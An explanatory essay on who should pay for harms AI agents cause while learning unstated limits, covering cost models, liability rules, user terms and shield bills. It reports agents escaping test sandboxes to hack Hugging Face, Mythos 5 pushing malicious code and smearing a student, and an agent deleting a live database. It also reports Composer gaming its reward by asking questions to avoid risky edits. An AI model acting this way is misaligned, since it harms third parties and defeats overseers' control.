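# Who bears the cost of harms an AI causes while learning unstated boundaries

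## Harm while learning, and the ways the law can place its cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, buying goods or driving, rather than only answering questions. Sometimes an agent does damage by crossing a limit that people expected it to respect but nobody had told it about, and it learns of the limit only by crossing it. Liability law is the set of rules courts use to decide when one party must pay for another's loss. The loss in these cases could fall on the person harmed, the user who gave the agent its task, the deployer (the business that put the agent to work), the developer (the company that made it), or a common fund that many people pay into. Lawyers and economists disagree about which it should be. The question is hard partly because the harm also reveals where the limit is, and that information is often useful to people other than the person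 harmed.

### Limits that nobody stated

An unstated boundary is a limit that people expect an AI system to respect, although nobody has told the system about it or built it in. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space and assumes it will spare active projects and files without a backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files follows the request literally but may destroy work that no one can replace.

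Crossing a stated limit is a different failure. In one example from *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of agent mistakes, a user tells the agent to delete an old draft, specifying the file by name, and the agent also deletes the final proposal. The limit would have been unstated if the user had asked the agent to clear out the old drafts and the final proposal had a misleading name.

An agent can find evidence of some unstated boundaries in its environment. *BARC-Bench* (2026), another test set, distinguishes between limits that are explicit in an agent's working environment, limits that are only implicit in it, and social norms, such as leaving private details out of a message with a wide audience. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed all their scenarios so that an agent could discover the hidden requirement by investigating first, for instance by checking whether a backup exists. But an agent may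 find no evidence of a custom that only the residents of one street know.

### Three kinds of learning

An AI system, or the people behind it, can learn of a boundary in three ways, and who retains that knowledge afterwards matters for liability.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine its responses, and they can change while the model is in use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights to match, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Because the scores are noisy and help only in large batches, one user's mishap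 probably makes little difference by itself.

An agent can also learn a rule during a task without any change to its parameters. If a user types "never touch the invoices folder", the sentence joins the agent's context, the material the model reads before each response. The rule disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with a fresh context but loads notes it saved about earlier corrections, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. These notes guide the model but don't guarantee that it will follow the rule. To rule out an action altogether, users have to set up a separate block, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

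The developer can also correct the system after an incident. Engineers read the complaint, work out what happened, and change the standing instructions, the permissions or the next round of training. The developer learns from the incident even if the agent that did the damage does not, and the correction reaches every customer with the next release.

Today's agents rely mostly on context and saved notes. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating parameters, which lead most operators to run agents on frozen models. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that new training can erase old abilities and that every update calls for a new safety evaluation. *RADE* (2026), a proposed design for safer deployment, recommends changing parameters less often than memory for similar reasons. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes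 text memory as the main way agents now accumulate knowledge. Tablan and colleagues work for a company that builds agent memory, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but an independent comparison suggests that notes work. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran one small model through 109 tasks in four environments. Replaying earlier attempts in its context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and also training the weights raised it to 51.6%.

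### Why to expect some breaches

Suppose that an agent never asks anyone anything. It faces 20 unstated boundaries, and each comes up in 1% of its tasks, independently of the others. The first time a boundary comes up, the agent crosses it, and that one breach teaches it the boundary for good. After T tasks, the chance that a given boundary has not yet come up is 0.99^T. The expected number of breaches is therefore

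20 × (1 − 0.99^T).

With an average loss of $5,000 a breach, the figures run like this:

| Tasks done | Breaches expected so far | Expected loss on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | $904 |
| 50 | 7.9 | $605 |
| 100 | 12.7 | $366 |
| 200 | 17.3 | $134 |
| 500 | 19.9 | $7 |

Nearly two thirds of the breaches fall in the first 100 tasks. These tasks make up the learning phase, the period of testing, trial release or early use when a system or its developer is still discovering the boundaries. More testing before release might reduce the number of boundaries left to learn from 20 to ten, or to three, but the curve would keep its shape. Only a developer who knew every boundary in advance could reduce that number to zero. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts its legal analysis from the same point, that AI systems, like people, make imperfect decisions, so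 wider use inevitably brings some harm.

One breach may not teach an agent a boundary for good. Tablan and colleagues had an agent attempt each of a set of simulated bank customers' requests four times, and told it after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. When it had solved a request, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, though some of the other 12% may be due to luck rather than forgetting. They also cite work by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it and dropped some behavioural constraints without notice. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points to an earlier problem, that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

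It is also unclear what an agent learns from a breach. An agent that has deleted the wrong file might store "leave that folder alone" or "find out who owns a file before deleting it", and only the second rule helps elsewhere. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) raises the general worry that repeated feedback may push agents towards narrow shortcuts. Experience can even make an agent less careful. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that when their agent could see its past attempts, it looked fewer things up and often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, though training the weights as well helped to restore those checks. A real agent could therefore easily commit more than 20 breaches.

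### Lessons shared and lessons kept apart

Suppose that instead of one agent there are 1,000 copies, one for each of 1,000 customers, and each copy does 500 tasks. If every copy gets a lesson the moment one of them learns it, the copies commit 20 breaches in total, at a cost of $100,000. If each copy has to learn alone, the same work for the same customers leads to 1,000 × 19.87, or about 19,900 breaches, at a cost of about $99 million.

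Delays in sharing corrections reduce the saving. If the fleet completes 1,000 tasks an hour and a correction takes five hours to reach the whole fleet, roughly Composer's cycle, each boundary comes up about 50 more times before the correction arrives. Across 20 boundaries, that means about 1,000 breaches instead of 20.

Some systems keep an agent's lessons local, and others share them. Claude Code stores its automatic notes separately for each project, on one machine, though a firm can write its own instructions and install them for all its staff. Tablan and colleagues' memory system makes a lesson available to every agent connected to it, across users and even across models. When they gave each of two different models the notes that the other had accumulated, success rose by 22 percentage points for one and 7 for the other, so lessons can carry over between models, with some loss. SiliconANGLE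 (2026) reported on a feature that Anthropic calls "dreaming", which reviews past sessions from several agents and picks out recurring mistakes that no single agent could see.

Sharing helps only where customers have boundaries in common. Knowing that deleted files may belong to an outsider is useful in any office, but knowing that the folder marked "misc" belongs to the auditors is useful only in the office where that is true.

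### What asking first costs and saves

The agent in the model never asks questions. To replace the 20 breaches with only 20 questions, it would have to recognise the 20 occasions that matter, and an agent that could do that would already know most of what it needs. An agent without that knowledge has to ask much more often, say once in every task.

Suppose the agent asks one question per task, each question costs $2 of somebody's time, and the agent learns as much from the answer as it would from a breach. Over 500 tasks, the questions cost $1,000 and prevent about $99,000 of harm. The saving per question shrinks as the agent learns. The first question prevents an expected loss of $1,000, but after about 620 tasks a question prevents less than the $2 it costs. If each task has 50 separate steps and the agent asks at every step, it spends $100 per task, and asking costs more than it saves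 after about 230 tasks. If each breach costs only $5, as a misfiled document might, even the first question costs more than it saves.

All this assumes that someone is available to ask and knows the answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that as agents gain autonomy, they work for longer without user input, leaving the user to set constraints beforehand or stop the agent after something has gone wrong. Among the user reports that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified, 4.2% concerned agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without permission, and 1.2% concerned agents that asked when they should have proceeded.

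Agents can also learn to ask questions for the wrong reason. Composer was scored partly on the edits it made, and it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the scoring.

### Who pays for the lesson

Twenty breaches at an average of $5,000 each come to $100,000. Spread over 100,000 later tasks, that is $1 a task, which few users would notice. But without a way to spread the cost, the people harmed when the agent first crosses a boundary lose $5,000 each on average, while later users get the better agent without paying for what it learned. The losses may also be very uneven, such as 19 trivial ones and one of nearly $100,000.

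This seems least unfair when the person harmed is a user who keeps using the agent and benefits from the lesson. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient on whom doctors use AI without the patient's knowledge. The patient is close to what lawyers call a third party, someone harmed by a system they didn't make, deploy, use or agree to. If each customer's agent learns alone, a customer's losses at least improve that customer's own agent. Sharing lessons among all the agents means far fewer people get hurt, but almost all the benefit of each injury then goes to strangers.

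By default, the law leaves a loss with the person who suffers it. Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe* that a court needs sufficient justification to shift the loss from the victim to whoever caused the damage. There are five competing rules for when, if ever, someone else should pay.

- If the loss lies where it falls, the person harmed bears it, from savings or through their own insurance.
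- Under negligence, whoever failed to take reasonable care pays for the harm that this failure caused. In most of Europe the injured person has to prove the harm, the fault and the causal link between them; courts in the United States and other common-law countries also require that the injurer owed them a duty of care. If everybody took reasonable care, the loss stays where it fell.
- Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. The injured person has to prove the defect but not carelessness. Some legal systems allow a development-risk defence, which frees the maker if no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time.
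- Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning those whose serious risk remains despite reasonable care. Lawyers often call product liability strict as well, but a claim against a maker still needs a defect, and a claim over a dangerous activity does not.
- Under no-fault compensation, a fund or an insurer pays anyone who proves an injury and its cause. Nobody has to show fault or a defect. The money may come from a levy on an industry, from taxes, or from a small charge on each use, like the $1 a task.

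The party that a court orders to pay may not be the one that finally bears the cost. Companies often sign indemnities, which are promises that one will cover the other's losses or liabilities, so a deployer that loses in court may be able to recover the money from the developer, or the developer from the deployer. A defendant may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, in which case the injured person bears the loss despite winning the case.

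### The file case and the robot case

Two invented cases give the rules something to work on.

In the file case, a firm has had an office agent for less than a month when an employee asks it to tidy a shared folder. With the firm's knowledge, an outside contractor has been keeping work files there under names that make them look like leftovers, and the agent deletes them. There is no backup, and the contractor loses $40,000. The employee is the user, the firm is the deployer, and the company that sold the firm the agent is the developer. The contractor is a third party who agreed to work for the firm but never agreed to anything about an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* calls this type of failure task overreach, in which an agent acts on people or matters that the request did not cover. Afterwards the agent saves a note about files that belong to outsiders, and the note stays with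 that one firm.

In the robot case, a delivery business is trying out a robot built by another company on a town's pavements. A hedge hides one driveway from the pavement, and by local custom everyone slows down there to let people out, though no sign marks the spot. The robot crosses at its usual speed and knocks down a pedestrian who is walking out without stopping to look, as she does every morning. She breaks her wrist and misses several weeks of work. The user is a customer some streets away who ordered lunch and had no say in the route. That evening the developer adds the driveway to the map all its robots use, and from the next day they all slow down there.

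## What AI agents have damaged in testing and early use, and who paid

In the file case and the robot case, nobody had stated the limit that the system crossed. Only a few of the real incidents that came to light in 2025 and 2026 involved an unstated boundary. In most of them, an agent broke a written rule or did something that the law forbids everyone to do. No payment to any of the victims is on record, but settlements are often confidential, so some may have been paid privately. The closest thing to compensation that is publicly known is the technical help OpenAI gave one company after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

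### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from one another, then searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test, and obtained credentials and some private data. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed among themselves during the incident.

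This boundary could be known before the breach, because OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and breaking into a stranger's computers is a crime whether or not the instructions for an exercise mention it. Some agents acknowledged the problem in their written reasoning. One noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and kept going. Another stopped because the task did not cover real outside systems, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part.

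Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 20 and told Hugging Face and the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI also later worked out that its current monitoring system, which did not cover this test, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That admission would probably help the injured party in a negligence claim.

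Hugging Face did most of the repair work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the weakness, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside investigators. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed a little of the work on to people who had no part in ExploitGym. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme that offers its models for cyber defence. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners. There is no record of any payment to Hugging Face or anyone else. OpenAI bore large costs too, including a pause in some training and delays to its research, but these did not compensate the people whose systems its models had entered.

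After the Hugging Face hack, a third organisation, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from unauthorized access and unfair business practices. If LASST wins the injunction, OpenAI may have to change how it develops its models, but the order will not compensate Hugging Face.

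LASST relies partly on a California law in force since January 2026. Under that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new claim, so LASST still has to show that OpenAI broke some other law. The computer crime statute it cites covers only knowing access, and LASST argues that OpenAI's staff either knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Separately, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Such a request often comes before an investigation, but it does not provide compensation.

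PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and that it found its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. These agents had also been set an exercise in breaking into computers, but Anthropic had told the model that everything around it was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests, neither was true, and the model treated real systems as part of the exercise. The companies running the test were at fault because the model had been given a wrong description of the boundary.

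The earliest of the three break-ins dates from April, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure in late July, so at least one organisation could not have heard about it from Anthropic for about three months. In August, a larger search of 481 million transcripts turned up a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports these dates and says almost no other developer could search on that scale. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a congressional letter asking Anthropic for its logs and a timeline of each break-in. There is no record of any payment to the four organisations.

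### The British test and its replay

In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

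In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed that the code was malicious and warned the maintainer, and the agent responded by using another fake account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report on August 4, which found no real-world harm. That seems right for the software, but Demir and the maintainer both lost time to the attack, and Demir was also the target of a smear attempt. There is no record of payment to either of them.

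AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood where the exercise ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they placed the model in simulated copies of the original test and questioned it about the test's scope. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

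Stating the limit made no difference to Mythos 5. This weakens the argument a developer might make that some harm is unavoidable in finding out where the limits are, because that argument applies only to a system that would have respected the limit had it known. The replays are imperfect evidence, since the people in them were simulated, and a model that suspected this might attack more readily than it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the attacks as important evidence, because the original attack on real people came with the same kind of reasoning. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not defend it as an honest mistake.

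### Written rules that agents broke for their own customers

Much less is public about harm to paying customers, probably because a business that loses data has little reason to publicize it. The best-known case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a Cursor coding agent running an Anthropic model was working in the company's test environment in late April when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem on its own and deleted the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds.

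PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, so the agent breached a stated limit. But PocketOS had also left a credential that could delete live data within the agent's reach, and its cloud provider did not require anyone to confirm the deletion. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud provider therefore all contributed in some way to the loss. PocketOS was the deployer and learned of the damage from its own missing data. No refund, credit or other payment to PocketOS is on record, so it appears to have borne the loss, and its car rental customers may well have suffered too.

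Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, argued in September 2026 that when companies have claimed an AI escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told. As Brinsa points out, the PocketOS case fits that description poorly because the agent broke its written rules. It did stay within the access that people had given it. A court deciding who should pay would have to decide whether the instructions or the permissions matter more, and Ferguson's remarks would not bind it.

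In an earlier case involving much less money, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 on his stored credit card in February 2025, though he had asked it only to look. OpenAI had announced that Operator was designed to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Fowler found out when the charge appeared, and no refund is on record.

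### A false tip, visa forms and a full fitness class

The closest real example of an unstated boundary is from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page inviting tips about unsolved murders. On the night of July 18, the model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic's instructions, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

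Strictly speaking, nobody had stated the limit. But a person given the same list would not have concluded that inventing a witness statement was allowed, and knowingly giving the police false information is usually a crime. A false murder tip is also arguably "destructive", although that stretches the word. This case is quite different from the hidden driveway because the unstated limit would be obvious to nearly everyone.

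Philadelphia police treated an AI agent's fake tip about an unsolved homicide as spam and never passed it to homicide detectives, so the damage was small. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the agent sent it, and took another nine days to inform the police department. The department complained mainly about the delay, which it called unacceptable. Police officials have since met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The city provided whatever staff time the incident took, and no payment to the city is on record.

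Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 together with several other incidents, including applications its agents had begun on the US State Department's visa website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 of these, one in May and 19 in August. Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction* (2026) explains that none went further because the agent had left required fields empty. A visa form asks mostly for personal data, so if the agent was working under the instructions Anthropic gave in the Philadelphia case, even starting to enter that data would have broken a stated rule.

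Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists cases in which Claude got around a token or fee requirement to reach data. Anthropic judged that all these incidents had minimal real-world impact, and says it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It has since limited its test models' access to live websites. However, where an agent obtained data that the owner sells, the owner lost at least the fee, and there is no record that anyone later paid it.

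Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The man had not told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone, presumably because it had not occurred to him that he needed to. If the hacking allegation is correct, the agent also did something illegal. The user gained, while the customer who lost the place was a third party, as was the studio. No refund or replacement booking is on record, and it is unclear when the customer or the studio learned that an agent was responsible.

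### The White House's demand for a remedy

On the day Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a statement saying that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act to "remedy any and all harm". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the statement did not specify the consequences of disobeying.

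Read literally, the task force's statement would make the developer pay for every loss, whether or not it had been careless. But the statement is not a statute, a regulation or a court order, and neither Eastland nor Kahn identifies a law that would make it binding. A court would be unlikely to let the fitness customer or the Philadelphia police sue under it. Legal experts told Eastland that even existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. The statement also includes no method for dividing a loss among several companies, which PocketOS would have needed.

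The statement's force is therefore mostly political. Kahn calls it the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies, and notes that the administration's earlier, voluntary arrangements carried an implied threat to restrict the release of new models. A company might well pay a victim to avoid such a restriction. The duty to disclose could matter more than the duty to remedy, because people who do not know that an agent harmed them cannot claim compensation. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and bills such as the one covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) would require incident reports. Neither step would make much sense if the statement had already created an enforceable duty.

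### The cases by victim

Most of the victims in the table below are third parties. This may reflect who publishes more than who gets hurt, since the developers and AISI found most of these incidents by examining their own tests, and nobody has made a comparable search for customers' losses. "None" in the last column means no payment or other remedy for the victim is on record.

| Case | Limit crossed | Victim | Who bore the loss | Remedy for the victim |
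|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's egg purchase, 2025 | Developer's own safeguard | User | The user, $31.43 | None |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Explicit instructions | Deployer | PocketOS, perhaps its customers | None |
| Four organisations in Anthropic's tests, from January 2026 | Law; the model had false information about its surroundings | Third parties | The organisations | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Law and technical barriers | Third party | Hugging Face | Help with investigation and defence from OpenAI; no payment |
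| Open-source project in AISI's test, July 2026 | Law and the scope of the test | Third parties | The maintainer and the student, in time | None |
| Philadelphia murder tip, July 2026 | Unstated in the instructions, though obvious | Third party | The police, in staff time | None |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Unclear; perhaps explicit instructions | Third party | The State Department, if there was any cost | None |
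| Australian fitness class | Unstated by the user; law, if the agent hacked the system | Third parties | The displaced customer and perhaps the studio | None |

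## The view that users accept the risk and new technology needs a shield from claims

In nearly all the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the loss stayed with whoever suffered it. There are two arguments for leaving it there, or at least for not making the developer bear it. The first is that people who choose an unfinished agent have accepted its mistakes. The second is that everyone benefits from early trials, and developers would run fewer of them if every mistake led to a claim.

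### Buying the risk

A firm that takes an early release gets it before its competitors, often at a lower price, and with a warning that the agent will make mistakes. A firm that dislikes the risk can wait for a later version. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, it would raise its prices, and careful customers would pay for the losses of those who gave an agent access to files they hadn't backed up.

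The customer also tends to know its own boundaries best. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a comment the agency received from Salesforce, which sells business software, saying that the customer, not Salesforce, knows the risk to the people affected. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects to a duty to disclose on the grounds that an AI lab cannot see the application a customer builds or check how the customer set it up. The same reasoning applies to a duty to pay, and it is quite persuasive when boundaries are unstated. In the file case, the firm knew that the contractor kept work in the shared folder, and the developer could not have learned this however much it worked on the model.

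Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. It can be implied, when someone understands a particular danger and goes ahead anyway, or express, when someone agrees in advance not to claim. The implied version fits badly here, because a user who knows an agent will cross some limits still doesn't know which ones. Developers therefore rely on written terms.

### What users agree to

OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can send messages and buy things. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions Dots take and the "content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, and take any mistaken purchase up with their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these duties to September 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible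 for "all Actions", which include changes to software and data, and say that users rely on those actions "solely at your own risk". Shops may have similar terms. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Instacart, a grocery service, that covers orders placed by AI agents the customer has enabled.

Both companies also limit what a customer can recover and require some customers to cover claims that outsiders bring. The figures for individuals come from the Anthropic terms above and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The figures for betas (products released for testing) come from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and OpenAI's business terms as quoted by ConductAtlas.

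| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most an individual can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| Most a business can recover over a beta | Nothing | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less |
| Who covers outsiders' claims | Business customers | Individual users; business customers in fewer situations |

Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. They would probably recover less, because OpenAI separately excludes indirect losses and lost data. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well, so its cap matters mainly if a court throws out that exclusion. For a beta, Anthropic applies the lower of two limits, so a business that paid $50,000 last year can recover at most $1,000, and one that paid nothing can recover nothing. OpenAI's general cap for businesses has exceptions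 for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, according to ConductAtlas.

The indemnity in Anthropic's consumer terms has no cap. Suppose a $20 subscriber's agent destroys $40,000 worth of a stranger's work, and the stranger wins a claim against Anthropic. As the terms are worded, Anthropic could ask the subscriber for the $40,000 plus legal fees. Business customers promise less. As ConductAtlas quotes the clause, they cover claims about the data they put in or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. This difference is hard to reconcile with the argument from consent, because a company with lawyers understands an indemnity much better than an individual subscriber.

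### Where consent runs out

Both companies concede that some places will not enforce all of these terms. California law governs OpenAI's terms for most users outside Europe. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient, partly because someone who needs treatment cannot bargain over the terms. Few people need an AI agent in that way, and courts generally let businesses divide losses between themselves, so the caps will probably hold for most commercial customers. They are less likely to hold for consumers, especially after a physical injury. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which NTIA quotes, called for legislation to stop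 software makers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract", but this remained a proposal.

A small deployer may make a different complaint, that it cannot inspect the model whose risks it supposedly accepted. Defenders of the terms can answer that it doesn't need to, because it can demand a lower price or decline. In the earlier example of an agent with 20 boundaries to learn, a firm whose agent learns alone should expect to lose about $99,000 over the first 500 tasks, and would want a discount of about that size if it knew this. But the figure depends on how often agents cross boundaries and what each breach costs, and a developer with thousands of customers can estimate both far better than any one customer can. Declining is more realistic, since a firm can refuse the agent altogether or keep it out of important folders. Finding a supplier with better terms may be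 harder. Even outside betas, Anthropic caps its liability to businesses at 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and OpenAI has a general cap too.

Developers can sometimes avoid paying without any waiver, because US courts consider the injured person's own fault. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) counts 12 states that reduce an award in proportion to that fault and 33 that also bar the claim once the fault reaches about half. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a person who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought the $31.43 eggs, had logged it into a grocery account with his card attached. Haykel worries that a developer could use a slip like that to avoid all liability.

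A contract in which the user accepts the risk binds only the people who made it, so a stranger whose files an agent damages or whose wrist it injures keeps whatever claim the law provides. The terms only determine which of the contracting parties pays in the end. The same is true of beta driving software, because the driver's agreement to supervise it doesn't bind people in other cars.

### The case for a shield

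The argument for a shield is that liability can deter trials worth running, whether or not anyone consented to the risk. For example, a trial might be likely to cause $100,000 of harm, earn the developer $60,000, and produce lessons worth $500,000 to competitors and later users, who get them free. The trial is well worth running, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $40,000 and cancel it, while one protected from claims would go ahead.

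Supporters add that the threat of claims could drive AI development to countries with weaker rules (The Fulcrum, *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*). Anthropic told NTIA that making developers solely responsible for every harm could hinder progress, an objection only to sole liability. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI would discourage people from using it and favour rich companies over start-ups. But Lyons wants the law to treat AI like everything else, and a special immunity would also depart from that principle.

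In the same example, a developer shielded from claims would also run a trial that did $2 million of harm, since none of the harm would appear in its accounts. The people hurt would bear the cost of lessons that benefit everyone else. A public grant of $50,000 would get the original trial run while leaving victims' claims intact. The case for a shield also depends on the lessons spreading. If the developer keeps them to itself, outsiders gain nothing that could justify taking away a victim's claim.

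### What the actual proposals would excuse

The main federal proposal for a shield is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would protect a developer from claims over errors its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the AI's known limits, how it was tested, and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The protection would cover ordinary carelessness, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

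One provision deals directly with learning by giving a developer that discovers a serious new way for its AI to fail 30 days to update its published documents. The developer would lose its immunity only for later harm caused by failing to do so. Neither the first person harmed nor anyone harmed in the following 30 days could claim against the developer, though they could still sue the professional. This shield would at least make the newly discovered failure public and give small deployers some of the information they need to price the risk.

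The bill is better suited to harm from bad advice than to harm from an AI's actions. It defines an error mainly as something false, misleading or incomplete, or as a failure to do what the product claims to do. An AI that deletes a stranger's file while competently tidying a folder may not have made an error in either sense. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, denied that it was "blanket immunity for AI" in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction.

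A California bill, SB 813, would offer AI developers protection in exchange for audits. In the May 2025 version, as Haykel describes it, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Haykel objects that the certifiers would need developers' business and might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. An auditor can check how a system handles known dangers, but probably won't discover an unstated boundary such as a custom on one street, so the defence would cover harms that the audit had done nothing to prevent.

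A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Utah and Texas have passed laws to create sandboxes for AI, and the White House wants Congress to create federal ones. Relaxing a rule usually protects the company from the regulator, for example from a fine or a licensing requirement. It does not cancel an injured person's claim for damages unless the legislature says so.

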